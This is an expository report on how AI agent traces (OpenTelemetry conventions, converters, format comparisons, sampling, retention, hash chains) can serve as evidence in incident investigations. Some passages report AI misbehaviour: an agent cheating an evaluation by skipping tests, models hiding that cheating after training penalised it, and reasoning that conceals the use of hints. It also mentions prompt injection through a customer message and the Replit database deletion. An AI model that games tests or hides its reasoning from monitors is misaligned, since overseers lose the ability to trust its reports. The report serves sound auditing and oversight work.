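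That repair works only if the converter knows how the instrumentation counted tokens. Newer instrumentation may follow OpenTelemetry's guide and add Anthropic's cached tokens to the input count itself. A converter that adds them again would record 19,000 input tokens instead of 10,000. The counting method can sometimes be inferred from the numbers. If a span lists 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 cached ones, the input count must exclude cached tokens. But 5,000 input tokens and 3,000 cached ones could mean a request of either 5,000 or 8,000 tokens, and an investigator would need the library's name and version to determine which.

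This ambiguity also occurs within a single company's records. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited 41,495 transcript files from twelve weeks of one deployment of coding agents. Of the 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, 46 fell below eight hours once he removed the longest gap between events. A converter could correctly copy each file's time span into a standard "session duration" field and still mislead readers about how long the agents worked. Bosch studied only one deployment, but the problem doesn't depend on the deployment's size. He proposes documenting what produced a number, what it counts and how it was validated before using it in governance, which a table of attribute names doesn't show.

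Lost structure can sometimes be repaired. Dotis (2026), in *Deep Dive into the OTel Normalizer groundcover built for GenAI (Part 2)*, describes the same model, called through the same tracing library, producing differently nested messages depending on whether the program used LangChain directly or LangGraph, a related framework for agents. A parser written for LangChain's messages fails on LangGraph's and shows raw JSON instead of a readable conversation, but a better parser fixes this. Dynatrace's mappings, however, discard information. They turn both a retriever and a reranker into `retrieval`, and they replace the number of tokens read from a cache with the flag `read`, so the number can't be recovered without the original data.

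A converter cannot recover facts that nobody recorded, as Dynatrace warns its users. It can make matters worse by filling the gap. OpenInference has no separate field for the model that answered, so Dynatrace's sample configuration copies the requested model into `gen_ai.response.model`. If the shop asked for `gpt-4` and a dated version answered, the translated span would give `gpt-4` in both fields. An investigator would take the second field as a record of which model answered, although its value was copied from the request.

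Arize is more careful in its commercial product, which converts in the opposite direction, from OpenTelemetry's names to OpenInference's. It keeps the original attributes and gives precedence to any OpenInference attribute already on the span. If it can't classify the operation with confidence, it leaves the span's kind unset, so a reader at least knows to look elsewhere.

Network traffic may contain the details lost in translation. Groundcover also sells a sensor that uses a technique called eBPF to read model requests and responses as they pass through the operating system. Dotis argues that this should be the better evidence where it conflicts with a library's span, partly because it shows version suffixes that the libraries strip. The sensor has trouble with compressed, truncated and streamed responses, and it has to be running before the incident.

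### Groves's comparison of libraries

Most of these losses happen before a trace reaches an investigator, and often before it reaches the collector. In a May talk, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) graded libraries described as producing OpenTelemetry data. He compared the names, types and message structure of each library's attributes with versions 1.37 and later of the conventions. He also checked whether the library preserves standard attributes that other software has already set.

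| Grade | Libraries | What Groves found |
|---|---|---|
| S | Pydantic AI, AWS Strands, Microsoft Agent Framework, LiteLLM, OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation | Standard names and structure, though the last two need an opt-in setting |
| A | OpenLIT, OpenLLMetry | Close, with some wrong values or unfinished message structure |
| B | Spring AI with Micrometer | Right names, but every value is text |
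| C | AgentOps, Vercel AI SDK, Langtrace | Older message formats, or their own names first and partial standard coverage |
| D | OpenInference, Langfuse | Adapters strip the `gen_ai.*` attributes and write their own |

The bottom grade matters most for evidence because an adapter that the shop installed for another purpose can delete standard attributes during export, even when the framework emitted them correctly. OpenLIT, in the A grade, also has a serious fault. It records tool calls as attributes on the parent span instead of as separate spans. In the refund run, the payment would therefore have no start or end time, and no later processing could supply them.

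Groves works for Datadog, which sells a backend that reads `gen_ai.*` spans, so libraries that follow the standard save his employer work. His ranking, which he calls "My Personal Totally Objective Tier List", is a practitioner's judgement without scores. The D grade would matter little to a company that uses Arize's or Langfuse's backend, because the rewritten names are the useful ones there. OpenInference can also emit both sets of names, according to Dynatrace, although coverage varies by model provider and framework.

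In *New component*, a 2024 proposal to OpenTelemetry, IbraheemA explained that Datadog's exporter silently mapped OpenTelemetry's meanings to Datadog's, which often confused users because they could not easily inspect the result before it was sent. IbraheemA proposed a separate processor that would do the same mapping where users could see it.

Groves left one group ungraded, the many companies that produce traces with their own code. Their traces ranged from perfectly conformant to ones with token counts under invented names and messages attached to unrelated spans. An investigator can look up the known faults of a public library, but in-house code may be undocumented, leaving only the memory of whoever wrote it.

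### Why these errors are silent

Suppose the shop made 500 refunds in November and switched from OpenInference's names to the standard ones after the first 300. An auditor searches for spans where `gen_ai.tool.name` is `issue_refund` and gets 200. The backend reports no error, because a span without that attribute is treated as a non-match, just like a span from the lookup tool. The auditor might then report that the agent made 200 refunds, with no reason to suspect that 300 are missing.

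Totals fail in the same way. Groves notes that a mismatched name makes a dashboard show zeros without raising an error, and *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a Chinese-language guide for practitioners, gives the same warning about filters after a library update. Groundcover collects data through both libraries and a network sensor, and it found mismatches between the two only when a customer searched across both. The setting that records content can also fail without warning. A developer working on OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop, julianocosta89, reported that messages were missing from its spans even though he had turned content capture on.

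When Villela put the normalizer, which handles only traces, in the pipeline for metrics or logs, the collector failed to start, so she noticed the mistake at once and fixed it. Collectors can't fail on every bad attribute, because an operator would rather have a trace with one field wrong than no trace at all. Datadog's May summary lists changes to the project in both directions. One type error in metrics that used to fail silently now returns an error, while the collector's general filter and transform processors now ignore errors by default instead of passing them on.

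Fngi recommends checking regularly that a dashboard covers as much data as it should. For refunds, one could compare the traces with the payment processor's ledger. If the ledger has 500 refunds and the traces have 200, something is wrong with the traces or the query. A search of the traces alone cannot catch such errors.

Software can also check the attributes themselves. According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design*, the project's Weaver tool compares what a running program emits with a registry, a machine-readable list of agreed attributes, and reports how far the program complies. Arize uses Weaver on its own libraries. Its *GenAI Conformance* describes a test program that runs the libraries against imitation model services with fixed responses, sends the traces to Weaver, and lists which standard attributes appeared and which were missing.

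Such a check would catch a misspelt name or a number sent as text. It would not catch the cached-token problem, because 1,000 and 10,000 are both valid integers. It would also miss a requested model copied into the field for the responding one. Catching these errors requires knowing the correct values in advance. Groundcover is building tests that send the same model responses through both of its routes and require identical output. These tests would find disagreements between the routes but miss any mistake that both share.

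### Ninety converters or twenty

The usual argument for a common format is that it requires fewer converters. Translating directly between ten formats takes 90 converters, because each format needs one to each of the other nine. With a common format, each of the ten needs only one converter into it and one out of it, for a total of 20. Adding an eleventh format takes 20 more converters without a common format and 2 more with one.

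The gap between direct translation and a common format grows when each format has several versions. Dotis counts three eras of OpenTelemetry's conventions, and estimated in April 2026 that a backend reading only the newest would fail on more than 90% of production traffic. If each of ten formats had three incompatible versions in use, direct translation would need 30 × 29 = 870 converters and a common format would need 60. These figures are upper limits, since one program can often handle several versions. Groundcover reduced many combinations of library, framework and model provider to four basic formats.

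An investigator doesn't need all 90 converters, such as one that turns LangSmith runs into Bedrock traces. Ten converters into whatever format the investigator reads are enough, and that format need not be an industry standard. A shared format saves work when many people are doing the same conversions. Five agencies with five different formats would need 50 converters in total, but they would need only 10 if they agreed on one format.

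Translating traces through a common format also loses whatever that format can't express, even if the formats at both ends could hold it. The arithmetic doesn't account for this loss. Suppose a reranker span from OpenInference goes through the normalizer, which labels it `retrieval`, and then to Arize's product, which translates it back. Without the original attributes, it would most likely come out as a retriever. Losing the record of a refund's approval would be more serious for oversight. The standard tool span has no field for the approval, so the common route would drop it unless the operator adds a custom attribute. Fiddler's direct mapping from Claude Code, however, keeps permission decisions.

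OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal that could narrow this gap. According to Datadog, the proposal will let other organisations publish their own conventions as machine-readable registries that build on the central one. A regulator or industry group could then define an approval field that software can look up and check, though each converter would still have to fill it in.

Existing software covers much less than the arithmetic assumes. The normalizer has built-in mappings for two sources, and users must define their own for any other, which Villela describes as painful. The list of formats may be shrinking, however. When she tested OpenLLMetry, she found none of its old `llm.*` names, because newer versions already use many of the standard ones. Arize has also donated OpenInference's instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. The proposal left out OpenInference's own conventions, so it doesn't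 settle which names existing users will keep. Traces they have already stored will still need translating.

### Whether AI makes translation cheap

If an AI agent can write a converter in minutes, writing 90 of them may be practical, and the case for a common format looks weaker. In the closest test so far, which OpenTelemetry described in November 2026, agents wrote instrumentation. This is harder than conversion because the agents have to find where a framework does its work before they can name anything. Even with Weaver's check, engineers still had to review both the agents' plan and the finished change.

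The agents in that arrangement could run the framework to see what it did and check the result against a registry. A converter's author may be unable to do either. A company with an undocumented in-house format has no registry to offer, and if the trace is from last year, it may no longer be able to provide a working copy of the framework. Groves adds that models tend to write the older, pre-1.37 names because most existing code uses them, and he advises giving a model the current documentation. He also suggests having a model compare raw spans with the conventions, which is an easy way to find the wrong names and types that account for much of the work.

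So the objection is right about much of the problem. An investigator who has the raw records from one incident could have a model write a converter just for that case, then check it by hand against a few spans, even if nobody had agreed on names beforehand. Comparing thousands of incidents is harder, because each converter has to stay correct as formats change, and a small error in one can look like a real difference between two companies' agents.

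Even when conversion is easy, it can't restore tool arguments missing from a span or determine from the numbers alone whether 5,000 tokens included the cache. A model asked to complete the record might well produce a plausible answer, as Dynatrace's sample does when it copies the requested model's name. In those cases, an investigator needs the original span and the version of the library that wrote it, but an operator who has turned on `remove_originals` may no longer have the original span.

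## What an investigator can reconstruct from each format

Suppose the shop has kept its original spans and later learns that the £40 went to the wrong customer. An investigator must then work back from the records to a cause. The records needed depend on what could have gone wrong, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to list the possible causes.

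### What an investigation needs

The framework adapts methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation and sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the harness code. Contextual factors are how clear the task was, whether the tools worked and what information reached the agent in a particular run. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use these cognitive terms as labels for observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

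For the refund, the framework suggests hypotheses like these:

| Possible cause of the wrong refund | Kind | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions dropped the identity check | System | Instructions in force that day, and a log of changes |
| The harness cut off part of the order record | System | The lookup's full result, beside the text the model received |
| The lookup tool returned another customer's order | Contextual | The lookup's full result, and the shop's database |
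| The customer's message contained a hidden instruction | Contextual | The message as the model received it |
| The model overlooked a name that didn't match | Cognitive | The model's full input and output |
| The model miscopied the order number | Cognitive | The arguments of the payment call |

A single wrong refund may have a cause of each kind, because a hidden instruction does harm only if the harness lets it through and the model follows it.

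A default OpenTelemetry trace contains none of the records in the right-hand column. With content capture on, it could hold most of them, but not the log of changes or the shop's database.

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Agent traces are activity logs, although that category covers the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsers in the harness. System documentation covers the exact version of the system, how the developer trained the model and what changed between versions. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the model to rerun the incident. Tool information includes what the tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and the tool's state before, during and after the call. For the refund tool, that state would show whether someone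 had already refunded the order.

Even a perfect trace standard would therefore supply only part of the evidence. It could help investigators obtain the rest by requiring traces to record the exact versions of the agent, model and tools, so that they know which documentation to request.

Ezell and colleagues also match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. User prompts help identify contextual causes, and change logs help identify system causes. The model's responses and actions, its reasoning, and metadata such as timestamps each help identify every kind of cause. Most formats record actions and times well, but reasoning is much harder to obtain and to interpret.

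Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, version details and a description of the tools, while developers and deployers keep complete logs for investigators who ask. This would suit a business that cannot publish its customers' messages. Their case study of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, relies on public information, so they did not test the framework on an incident with complete records.

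### Solozobov's comparison of six formats

In May, a small pilot study in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined whether existing formats supply this kind of evidence. Solozobov, an independent researcher, ran a program called the Decision Trace Reconstructor on one example trace from each of six sources. The OpenTelemetry example represents Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports traces in that format.

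The program first breaks each trace into fragments, such as messages, tool calls and changes of state, and puts them in order. It then links each action to the prompt or planning step that led to it and decides where one decision ends and the next begins. Finally, it uses the fragments to fill in seven properties of the decision and grades each one:

- **Full:** the necessary fragment is present and complete.
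- **Partial:** fragments exist, but the evidence is split or incomplete.
- **None:** no fragment of the necessary type appears. Solozobov's term is "structurally unfillable".
- **Opaque:** the evidence exists in principle, but an outsider can't inspect it.

| Property, with its equivalent in the refund run | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry/Vertex | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
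| Inputs: the message and order record | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis: the 30-day rule | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None |
| Operator identity: who was behind the agent | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Authorisation envelope: the limits on refunds | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Reasoning trace: the model's deliberation | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
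| Output action: the payment call | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Post-condition state: the account afterwards | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

To calculate the score, Solozobov counts a full mark as 1, a partial mark as 0.5 and the other grades as 0, then divides the total by seven. The OpenTelemetry example has full marks for inputs, operator identity and output action, so it scores 3/7, or 42.9%. Bedrock has full marks for everything except reasoning and scores 6/7, or 85.7%.

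The MCP example also scores 3/7, but with two full marks and two partial ones. Despite the equal scores, an investigator could find the limits on the agent's authority in the MCP example but not in the OpenTelemetry one. Solozobov therefore treats the grades as the main result and does not rank the vendors.

The formats differ most on policy, which was fully recoverable from three examples and absent from the other three. The state after the action was fully recoverable from three examples, partly recoverable from one and absent from two. For an auditor, OpenTelemetry's gaps are the most worrying, since policy, authority and the resulting state are all missing. Solozobov attributes these gaps to the conventions, which define names for many things but don't require evidence of these three. An operator could supply that evidence in custom attributes without changing the format. MCP's gaps arise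 because it records individual protocol messages instead of the steps of a run, and because the example had no fragments for policy or operator identity.

Solozobov also graded two cases for comparison. His own vendor-neutral design scored 85.7%. A reconstruction of the 2025 Replit database deletion, based on public reports, scored 42.9%, the same as the OpenTelemetry example, although nobody outside the company had used its internal trace.

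### Always the action, never the reasoning

Every example received a full mark for the output action, as expected, since an agent trace without tool calls would be of little use to a developer. But the examples include the contents of their tool calls, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

No example received any marks for reasoning, partly because of the study's method. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026), which specifies the method, classifies the reasoning trace as opaque. When the program can't inspect steps inside a model, it uses the authorisation envelope instead, according to its published description, *Decision Trace Reconstructor* (2026). The six opaque grades therefore don't show that the six formats have nowhere to store reasoning.

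Bedrock's traces, for example, have the `rationale` field described earlier. The pilot treats their orchestration part as information about routing and tool selection, and grades the reasoning opaque. That choice is defensible because a stated rationale may not be the real one, but it fits poorly with the pilot's own definition of reasoning, which includes chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and verbalised rationales.

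The reasoning row lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking. Without it, Bedrock and OpenAI would score 6/6, LangSmith and Anthropic 5/6, and OpenTelemetry and MCP 3/6.

### How much one example can show

All six examples came with the program. Solozobov wrote them by hand to demonstrate its converters, and their identifiers, times and tool-call contents are placeholders. Bedrock's full mark for policy depends on a single step that names the policy "refund-policy-v3". Solozobov acknowledges that the grade would have been "None" without that step. One such detail changes a score by a seventh, or 14.3 percentage points, and the whole gap between Bedrock and OpenTelemetry equals three such changes.

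The pilot therefore cannot grade a vendor's format on its own, because each grade also depends on the operator's settings, the program's converter and the contents of the example. For example, a real Bedrock customer might never name a policy, and a careful OpenTelemetry user might name one in every trace. The formats may also have changed since version 0.1.0 of the program, which dates from April.

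Solozobov designed the schema, wrote the program and did all the grading. Others can use the published files to check the calculations, but not whether a second person would have drawn the categories the same way. For operator identity, for example, the method paper distinguishes the actor's identity from the authority behind it, but version 0.1.0 combines them. A full mark in that row could therefore leave open who gave the refund agent access to the payment tool.

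The grades also measure only whether evidence is present. Anthropic's example gets a full mark for the state after the action, but a false "refunded" from a faulty harness would presumably get the same mark.

One example per format is still enough for a modest conclusion: a trace can follow a recognised format and contain nothing about the policy or authority behind an action. Solozobov calls the opposite assumption, that having a record means having enough evidence for an audit, the "container fallacy". His method paper expresses sufficiency as a relation:

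S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E

Here Q is the set of questions an outsider may ask, P is the set of properties of a decision, and E is the set of available sources of evidence. 2^E is the set of all possible combinations of those sources. Whether a trace is sufficient therefore depends on the question. For example, the refund trace may be sufficient to show whether the agent issued a refund, but not whether it had permission.

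The pilot also suggests that investigators could get some of the benefit of a shared standard for cross-vendor analysis by agreeing on which questions to answer. Solozobov used the same seven questions to assess six formats by writing a converter for each, without any agreement among the vendors. Agreeing on questions would not supply information missing from the records, however, and three of the six examples had no policy to convert.

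A stronger test would use real traces. Solozobov promised a benchmark with 20 to 50 real traces per format and two people grading, but apparently had not published it by early December 2026. In the method paper, Solozobov had already run the program on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents, with completeness between 53.6% and 100%. Solozobov says those figures show how the program behaves and are not outside validation.

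*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026), a July follow-up, examines a different problem, whether the records from a safety test are good enough to support the test's conclusion. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 on a check of twelve fields, which is further evidence that similar-looking records can differ greatly in content. But the study used only one real testing framework, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, along with generic agent traces, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison between vendors.

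### Reasoning as a recorded field

If a format did keep the model's reasoning, an investigator would have good reason to read it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which describes an OpenAI agent that cheated in an evaluation by skipping tests. The agent's plan was evident in its chain of thought. In the refund case, a line such as "the name is different, but the order number matches" would point the investigator to the model's decision rather than the lookup tool.

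Often there is no such text to read. The operator may have left content capture off, or the harness may have discarded the reasoning once it had the answer. OpenTelemetry's newer conventions can record the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace might show that the model generated 900 tokens of reasoning but include none of the text. If the model's vendor returns only a summary, the shop can store only that. The summary might well omit the remark about the name, which would have seemed minor at the time.

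Even complete text can mislead, because a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints to the answers. When the models used a hint, their visible reasoning revealed it in only a minority of cases. Older experiments found that answers could stay the same even after researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning that supposedly led to them.

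Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator who reads a harmless chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model against certain kinds of reasoning. The trace won't contain that information, which belongs to what Ezell and colleagues call system documentation.

Wang and colleagues treat a model's stated rationale as a declaration because the model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

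Recorded reasoning can still help an investigator. The July paper by Solozobov cites a 2025 finding by Guan and colleagues that monitoring chains of thought was more effective in practice than monitoring actions alone. If the record shows a plan to ignore the identity check, followed by a refund without one, the investigator has a strong lead. If no such plan appears, the investigator can infer little about whether the check influenced the model.

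According to Wang and colleagues, recording more detail won't establish whether a decision depended on a piece of information. That depends on what would have happened without the information, which no log of the actual run can show. They recommend logging at the step level, using the remaining budget to make runs replayable, and having people judge whether the evidence supported the action.

In the refund run, an investigator could repeat the second model call 20 times with the original order record and 20 times with the customer's name changed. If the model asked for the refund equally often in both cases, the name probably had little influence. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so the test would show the model's tendencies, but it would be better evidence than the model's own explanation.

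Such a replay needs the exact input, the same model version and the same settings. None of the traces that Solozobov scored in the July study met the conditions for a replay. The sample was small and the study did not compare vendors, but a default OpenTelemetry trace would also fail because it doesn't include the input.

### AgentTrace and TRACE

Some researchers have proposed richer records to close these gaps. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent on three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, with their timing and outcome. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers and any reasoning. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as web services, databases and files. The records share trace identifiers, and the package can export them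 as OpenTelemetry spans, so a company could adopt it without replacing its backend.

The contextual surface would add the most to the refund record. Suppose the payment failed but a faulty harness reported success to the model. AgentTrace instruments the library that sends web requests, so it could record the payment service's error separately from what the harness reported. That record would help an investigator establish the state after the action, one of the properties missing from the pilot's OpenTelemetry example.

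AgentTrace would do less for the other missing properties. It logs reasoning only when the model's output contains a marked section of it, and its schema has no dedicated fields for policy or permission. Its record of actions could also lack detail, because the published algorithm stores summaries of a function's arguments and result. AlSayyad and colleagues mention details that include the number of arguments and the type of the result. A summary of the payment call as "two arguments" would omit the £40 amount. AlSayyad and colleagues present low overhead as a design goal but report no measurements of it, or of how much the logs help an investigator.

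TRACE, which stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, is aimed at the missing justification. Chang and Chang propose a schema for recording why a system was entitled to act, together with a rule that it may make no lasting change without such a record. In the refund run, it might work like this:

1. Before the payment, a program called the writer records the claim that order K-1182 qualifies for a refund under the 30-day policy.
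2. The writer adds the evidence, such as the delivery date from the lookup, and any unstated assumption. Here the assumption is that the person asking is the buyer.
3. If nothing supports that assumption, the writer gives the record the status `defer` and lists an identity check as missing.
4. The software that controls payments reads the record, holds the refund and adds its decision to the record.
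5. After the check, the writer adds a revised version and keeps the old one.

Chang and Chang illustrate the same sequence with a flood rescue. A forecast gives a boat a 92% chance of success on one route, but the record also shows that the forecasting model cannot handle the conditions. The system holds the boat and sends a drone, which finds the channel blocked. Chang and Chang invented the figures for this example and left an experimental test to future work.

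An auditor could use a record like this to compare the delivery date with the policy and judge whether the refund was justified, without knowing what went on inside the model. That would be enough for many disputes. But to prevent another wrong refund, the shop would also need to know why the model proposed this one, which a record of justification can't show.

If a language model writes the record, it is again a declaration, though one with separate parts that others can check. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their checks test whether the fields are consistent, and that a writer that invents evidence can pass all of them. A favourable verdict also doesn't authorise a refund, so the shop would still have to decide who may approve one and up to what amount.

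The extra work TRACE requires may be a greater obstacle to its adoption. Its basic record has 33 fields, whereas OpenTelemetry requires two attributes on an `invoke_agent` span. Few shops would accept that work for every £40 refund, although they might for a £4,000 one. For larger refunds, running both TRACE and AgentTrace would help. If a TRACE record cited a delivery date from the order database, an investigator could use the AgentTrace log to confirm that the agent had queried the database beforehand, and to confirm the date itself if the log had kept the result.

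## What turns a trace into evidence

Even a full record of the refund is useless to an investigator if the shop has discarded it, and weak evidence if the shop could have altered it. The company that holds the record may want to do either to avoid blame.

### From the payment to the investigator

The payment span can disappear or change at several points before an investigator reads it.

| Where the record is | What can happen to it | What the investigator would notice |
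|---|---|---|
| The shop's program | Instrumentation misses the payment, or a sampler skips the whole run | Nothing |
| The collector | A filter drops the span, or a redaction rule removes the amount | Perhaps a gap or a missing field, if the rest of the trace survives |
| The backend | The retention period ends, or an administrator edits or deletes the span | Nothing, unless the backend also logs what administrators do |
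| The handover | The shop chooses which traces to send | Nothing, because the set looks complete |

Operators have good reasons for much of this removal. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank where a program's launch command contained a password. The instrumentation copied the whole command onto every span. Nobody knew to look for the password because nobody had decided to log it, and the spans went to the bank's outside monitoring vendor.

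Cost is the other reason. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, reports that companies never query around half of the metrics they collect. Companies have similar reasons to discard some agent trace data. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes coding agents' output as expensive to store and hard to make sense of.

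Operators can easily set the collector's filter to drop any item that meets a condition. Honeycomb notes that if there are several conditions, meeting one is enough. Ubuntu's *How to selectively drop telemetry using opentelemetry-collector* explains that changes carry through the rest of the pipeline. The backend therefore never receives the original. An operator that drops every span under 50 milliseconds to reduce noise might also drop the record of the permission check that ran before a payment.

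### Sampling one refund at three companies

*Manage application data volume*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Observe, gives a sampling configuration that reduces data volume by keeping one trace in ten. Observe advises sampling whole traces because a trace with randomly missing spans is hard to debug.

That advice works within one company, but the refund leaves records at the shop, the model vendor and the payment processor. If each keeps 10% of its traces and chooses them independently, the chance that all three keep their part of a given refund is

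0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 100,000 refunds, only 100 would have a complete three-part record, while about 27,100 (1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%) would have a part kept by at least one company. An investigator would therefore find only part of the record far more often than all of it.

If the companies shared one decision about which traces to keep, 10,000 of the 100,000 refunds would have complete records, and each company would store no more than before. The shop could make the choice when the run begins and send it with the `trace_id`, or all three could apply the same rule to the identifier, such as keeping a trace if its `trace_id` falls in the lowest tenth of possible values. Either method requires the companies to agree on an identifier and a rule beforehand. This is one of the clearest benefits of a shared standard, because a converter cannot recover discarded spans.

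If the shop decides which runs to keep, it also decides which records the other companies discard. A dishonest shop could mark an awkward run as not worth keeping, or give it an identifier outside the range being kept. Even if every company is honest, a 10% sample will miss nine in ten disputed refunds. Sampling works well for estimating an agent's speed or cost. For disputes, an operator would do better to decide what to keep after each run has finished, and to keep every run in which money moved.

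### Retention

A joint record is complete only until one party deletes its part. Suppose the shop keeps traces for a year, the processor for six months and the model vendor for one month. If a customer complains after seven weeks, the vendor's part is already gone. Under a zero-retention agreement, the vendor doesn't store requests and answers after processing them, so its part never existed. If the shop's trace contains only a `response_id`, that ID then refers to nothing. An operator that chooses zero retention for privacy therefore has to keep its own copy of whatever it may later need to explain.

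Draft audit standards recommend keeping records for longer than a debugging team would need them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, recommends 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and six months for others. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) compares the legal and industry minimums and recommends at least 12 months for all records. These recommendations are binding only if a law or contract adopts them.

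### Hash chains

Keeping a record doesn't protect it from editing. The usual first protection is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same value, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

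hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so a format uses a fixed value in its place, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the shop's log has three entries: the lookup, the payment of £40 and the reply. If someone changes £40 to £4 in the second entry, its hash will no longer match the stored h₂, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

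The editor can repair the break by recalculating h₂ and h₃. A computer does this almost instantly, so a chain that only the shop holds offers little protection against the shop. The chain becomes useful once somebody else has a copy of h₃, because the shop then cannot change any of the three entries without producing a final value that differs from the copy.

A chain also doesn't reveal whether entries are missing from the end. If someone deletes the reply, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Sharif recommends closing each session with an entry that includes the number of records. A missing closing entry would be suspicious, but a crash could also explain it, and a person who can rewrite the log can also write a new closing entry.

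### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature adds a secret, the signer's private key, to the calculation, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An administrator without the private key can no longer alter an entry and repair the log to hide the change. The key's owner still can, so when the shop signs its own log, the signature mainly protects against outsiders and junior staff.

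The owner of the signing key can alter a record and sign it again, so someone else has to hold a copy of the record. A transparency log is a list, run by another party, that accepts new entries and never changes or removes old ones. The shop submits each record, or only its hash, and gets a signed receipt. An investigator can later compare the shop's record with the log. The comparison also exposes a shop that shows different versions of its history to different readers.

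Many systems use a Merkle tree to avoid submitting every hash separately. The software hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Only the root has to be sent outside the system. For a batch of 128 entries, someone holding one entry needs only seven other hashes to prove that it was in the batch.

| Problem | Hash chain held by the operator | Chain signed by the operator | Signed chain with an outside copy of its latest hash |
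|---|---|---|---|
| One altered entry, later hashes unchanged | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Operator rewrites and re-signs everything | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Deleted tail | Misses | Misses | Detects up to the copied hash |
| Two versions for different readers | Misses | Misses, unless the readers compare | Detects |
| Event never recorded | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| False entry, signed correctly | Misses | Misses | Misses |

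No cryptographic method helps with the last two rows, because these methods start from whatever entry the recorder wrote. If a faulty harness reports "refunded" after a failed payment, the chain will preserve the false report. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, acknowledges that a valid signature on one of its own records proves neither that the record includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true.

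### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Privacy law can require the shop to erase a customer's data, which would normally break the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and hash but not its content. The next entry still refers to the original hash, so a checker can confirm that the tombstone is in the right place. The investigator can see that a tool call existed and that the shop deleted its content for a stated reason. The tombstone doesn't show whether that reason was genuine, so the shop could use the same procedure to delete a record because it was embarrassing.

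*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes redaction receipts for individual fields removed before signing. Each receipt records the field, the hash of its original value, the policy behind the removal and the time. If the processor still has the original value, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt.

Hashes hide predictable values poorly. If a refund's parameters are only an order number and an amount, a person can hash likely combinations until one matches, although Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content. This might help investigators if the shop has lost the original, but it could also let someone with access to the log recover data that the shop believed it had removed.

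### Agent Flight Recorder and the cost of protection

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder with these layers and tested it on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions and every reordering. It missed changes to the final event because no later event could reveal them. Adding Merkle batches made those changes detectable. Only outside copies of the roots, which the recorder placed on a public blockchain, exposed a second version of the history.

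The simulated attacker was not very capable. It made edits without recalculating the later hashes, and an attacker who recalculated them would have defeated the bare chain at every position. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a truncated log after an attacker has taken over the machine requires copies stored elsewhere.

The protection added little processing time or storage. The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected blockchain fees of $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Their system hashes and signs records, which can stay encrypted. Each event has its own key, so the shop could show an auditor three disputed refunds without revealing the others.

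Batch size matters more than the fee for a small operator. An operator that records 100 events a day would take a day to fill a batch of 100, and until the batch closes, there is no outside copy to check for rewritten entries. Sending a root every hour would mean 720 submissions in a 30-day month, which would cost about $1.65 at the projected low-cost rate.

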